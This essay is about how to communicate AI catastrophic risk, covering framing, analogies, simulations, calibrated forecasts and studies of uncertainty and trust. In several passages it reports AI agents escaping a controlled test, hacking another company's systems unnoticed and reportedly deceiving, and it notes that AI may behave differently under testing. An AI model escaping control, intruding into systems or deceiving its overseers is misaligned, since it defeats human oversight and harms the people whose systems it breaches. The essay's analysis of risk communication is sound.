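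### The case for naming the worst risk

When speakers mainly fear losing control of AI but talk about jobs, their listeners learn about jobs but can't weigh the argument about loss of control, because they haven't heard it. Listeners who later discover the speakers' main worry may feel manipulated, though nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

Kestin and Soares' Harvard event comes close to testing the effect of speaking plainly. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone, then had a conversation of about 35 minutes that included counterarguments, and took questions. Afterwards, 29 of the 89 respondents raised their estimate of the risk and six lowered it.

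People also became more confident in their estimates. Confidence rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale overall, and those who had known only a little gained most, at 0.8 points. One evening with an advocate is a weak reason to become much more certain about a question that divides experts, so the event may have persuaded these newcomers more than it informed them. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which 79% of participants said that about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks had raised their concern, but people's own reports of what changed their minds are unreliable.

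No experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to hear about either everyday harms or catastrophe first and then checked how well their beliefs match the evidence. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether headlines about catastrophe distract people from present harms, which is a different question.

In July and August 2026, Engagious tried combining the two approaches in dial tests, where participants turn a dial to show their reaction to a script as they hear it. The scripts were meant to start with present problems and then move on to catastrophe. In the first round, the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second round replaced these warnings with the story of OpenAI's escaped agents, which most participants hadn't heard. Engagious reports that participants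 then stopped seeing talk of catastrophic risk as scaremongering.

Engagious gives no participant numbers, and it changed other parts of the script too. Still, the result is roughly what one would expect from people weighing evidence, since a real incident should count for more than a warning from an executive whose motives listeners distrust. The second script also acknowledged that the danger sounds like Hollywood, and participants responded by mentioning *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. These films may have made the danger easier to picture, but they may also have suggested a machine that hates people, which misalignment doesn't require.

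### What a comparison brings with it

Warnings often compare AI with something familiar, which gives listeners a set of past cases to judge it by. A comparison can therefore change how risky they expect AI to be without giving them any new evidence. *AI is Like…*, a review of metaphors for AI, lists comparisons with fire, electricity, nuclear weapons, a therapist and the next stage of evolution. Comparisons with nuclear technology, social media and aviation each bring up different memories and mislead in different ways.

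| Comparison | What it may bring to mind | Where it fits | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Bombs, Chernobyl | Great benefits and great dangers, rivalry between states | AI has uses almost everywhere, private companies build it, and software is easy to copy and hard to detect |
| Social media | Unhappy teenagers, distrusted companies | Products reach millions before anyone knows their effects | Platforms mostly pass on what people post, while AI agents can act without a person directing each step |
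| Aviation | Routine safety, rare crashes | Testing, licensing, accident investigation | Aircraft can't copy themselves or behave differently during an inspection |

Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. The same approach works for AI accidents that people survive, but not for one that ends civilisation.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz reports most of the differences in the table's first row but argues that they can make the comparison useful. For example, the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, as an attempt to secure American dominance, and rejected it. People drafting an AI treaty can learn from that failure without believing that AI resembles nuclear technology.

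Hatz's defence works for scholars who have a whole chapter to explain themselves, but someone who hears one sentence gets only the image, without the explanation. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined objections to the May 2023 statement that ranked AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some people objected to the ranking, and one called AI "nothing compared to wars or pandemics". Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons may provoke a backlash, even among people who would support action on AI. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

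*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024) calls social media an imperfect but helpful comparison for regulators. People who regret social media may find the comparison persuasive for the wrong reason, because what they have learned is mostly about companies.

No published experiment seems to have compared these analogies by measuring how dangerous people think AI is after hearing them. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) lists metaphors the institute tried out, including an amplifier, a telescope and a router saw, but they were meant to explain bias.

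Without such experiments, a sensible precaution is to say which feature a comparison is about and to name one that differs. A speaker might say that AI, like a new drug, needs testing before release, but that, unlike a drug, it might behave differently during testing than after release.

### Simulating a danger

People who sample outcomes choose differently from people who read the odds, so letting people sample a simulated danger may be useful when there are records to base the simulation on. For floods, a programmer could use a long run of river records to let a homeowner live through 1,000 simulated years on their street. Loss of control of AI has no such records. If AI escaped in 100 of a simulator's 1,000 runs, that 10% would only be the figure its programmer had typed in, but users might feel that they had learned it from experience.

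A simulation can also make a possible future feel real without giving its odds. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write a story about their own lives after an imagined event, with AI suggesting the next words. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the event was a 14-month wait to see a specialist after cuts to medical training grants. In another, with 894, it was a cyberattack on satellites.

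Writing these stories made the risks feel closer than reading an expert's story on the same subject did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Support for related policies rose by 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.54 in the second. The effects tended to be larger among people who knew less about the subject.

A story about satellites going down doesn't show how often that is likely to happen. It may help someone who had never thought about the danger, or it may make them overrate it, and the experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these effects. A similar tool for AI catastrophe would probably have the most influence on the people least able to check its story.

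No known study has let people sample AI systems' good and bad behaviour at realistic rates and then measured their view of AI risk. Researchers could do this for present systems, because they can count how often an agent breaks its rules in tests. Ordinary use can't replace such a study, because people rarely see anything alarming in everyday tasks like those in Haslberger and colleagues' trial.

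### How a demonstration can mislead

Showing people a real system misbehaving can correct the belief that AI only looks things up in a database. But an audience usually sees only one run. If an agent breaks its rules once in every 200 runs, a presenter who runs it 1,000 times has a 99% chance of getting at least one clip to show. The presenter would also have a clip if the agent broke its rules in half its runs. The clip proves that the behaviour is possible, but it is almost no evidence of which of these two agents the audience is seeing.

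A demonstration of an AI agent misbehaving can also mislead if the agent was told to reach its goal at any cost, could succeed only by cheating, or ran without its normal safeguards. Companies can mislead in the other direction by showing only the one run in which their assistant booked the right flight. An honest presenter would say how many runs there were, how many went wrong, what the instructions were and how the setup differed from normal use.

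### Stating a warning so that people can check it

Calibration is how closely the confidence people express in their claims matches how often those claims prove true. Nobody can check the calibration of "AI could kill us all" because it includes no probability or date.

Suppose Leila thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will escape human control and cause a catastrophe by the end of 2036. She should keep this forecast separate from what AI systems have already done, because a listener can accept a report such as "Agents escaped a test in 2026" and still doubt her forecast.

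She should also say what would count against her. If some event would raise her estimate, its absence has to lower it. Suppose she thinks another escape within two years is as likely as not, and that it would raise her estimate to 7%. Her estimate today should equal the average of the two she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is:

5% = (0.5 × 7%) + (0.5 × 3%)

Two years without an escape should therefore lower her estimate to 3%. If it would stay at 5%, she is counting only the bad news. But those years count fully only if somebody would have noticed an escape, and in 2026 neither company noticed at first.

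Even then, a single forecast of 5% is almost impossible to score, so Leila needs a record of smaller and nearer predictions. If she makes 40 separate predictions at 25% each, about ten should come true. If only three do, she is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about once in 200 times. She should publish her failures as well as her successes, because people need both to judge how far to trust her next warning. A good record on small questions is still only indirect evidence about her judgement of catastrophe.

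### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Speakers may fear that admitting doubt will make people stop listening. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text with a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain (1,484,000). Some read only the figure, while others also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

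| What people read | Trust in the figure | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal caution | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to trust, but the verbal caution lowered trust in the figure by one point. A second experiment found the same effects on trust in the figure, but no loss of trust in the writers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment on COVID-19 statistics, with 10,519 people. It found that a range may slightly lower trust in a number but doesn't affect trust in its source.

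Admitting uncertainty early can also help speakers keep some trust if they turn out to be wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes an experiment in which people learned that a COVID-19 vaccine worked less well than a government representative had said. Their trust in the representative generally fell, but less so if the representative had admitted uncertainty in the first message.

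These studies apply to AI only by analogy. The unemployment range is about 5% either side of the figure, whereas estimates of an AI catastrophe run from a fraction of one per cent to well over 10%. Gretton and Mastroianni also report that people often react badly to disagreement among experts and may prefer narrow ranges to wide ones. An honest account of AI risk may therefore reduce trust in the speaker somewhat. Naming the person or group behind each estimate at least lets listeners see who disagrees.

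*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites an analysis of 127 papers that found frightening messages generally worked, and worked better when they included advice on how to respond. A person can respond to a virus by getting vaccinated, but can do little about misalignment except support a policy. Listeners should be able to judge whether the policy is good separately from whether the danger is real.

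### One finding, two listeners

Leila wants to tell two people about the OpenAI incident that Reuters reported. Priya, a teacher, uses a chatbot every day and has never had a serious problem with it. Marcus believes that years on Instagram made him anxious. Engagious identifies the hacked company as Hugging Face and says that the model also engaged in deception, but it gives no details, so Leila leaves the deception out. She tells both of them:

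> In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI got out of a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company noticed at first. The rest of this warning is a forecast, and I'm much less sure of it. I think there's about a 5% chance that AI will escape human control and cause a catastrophe by the end of 2036. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a decade at more than 10%. In 2022, a group of people with good forecasting records typically put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%. I'll raise my estimate to about 7% if another AI system breaks out in the next two years, and lower it to about 3% if none does and people have looked properly.

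Only her introduction differs. To Priya she says:

> Your chatbot has worked well for you for two years. That's good evidence that it's useful and unlikely to do you serious harm tomorrow. It's much weaker evidence about agents that carry out long tasks on their own, or systems that nobody has built yet.

To Marcus she says:

> You've seen a company sell something to millions of people before anyone knew what it would do to them. That's a good reason to check what AI companies tell you. But Instagram mostly did what its makers built it to do, and I'm worried about an AI system doing things its makers didn't want.

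Leila introduces the warning differently to Priya and Marcus because they might make opposite mistakes. Priya might dismiss it because her chatbot is pleasant, and Marcus might accept it because he is angry with technology companies. Leila doesn't tell Marcus that AI is a repeat of Instagram, although that would probably persuade him more. She could check that she was being fair by letting them read each other's messages. If either felt that the other had heard a different story, she would have changed the substance of the warning as well as the introduction.

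Nobody has tested these messages. A researcher could do so by asking Priya and Marcus a week later what the agents did, how likely Leila thinks a catastrophe is, and what would change her mind. If both answered correctly, the warning would have informed them, even if Priya still thought a catastrophe very unlikely and Marcus didn't.
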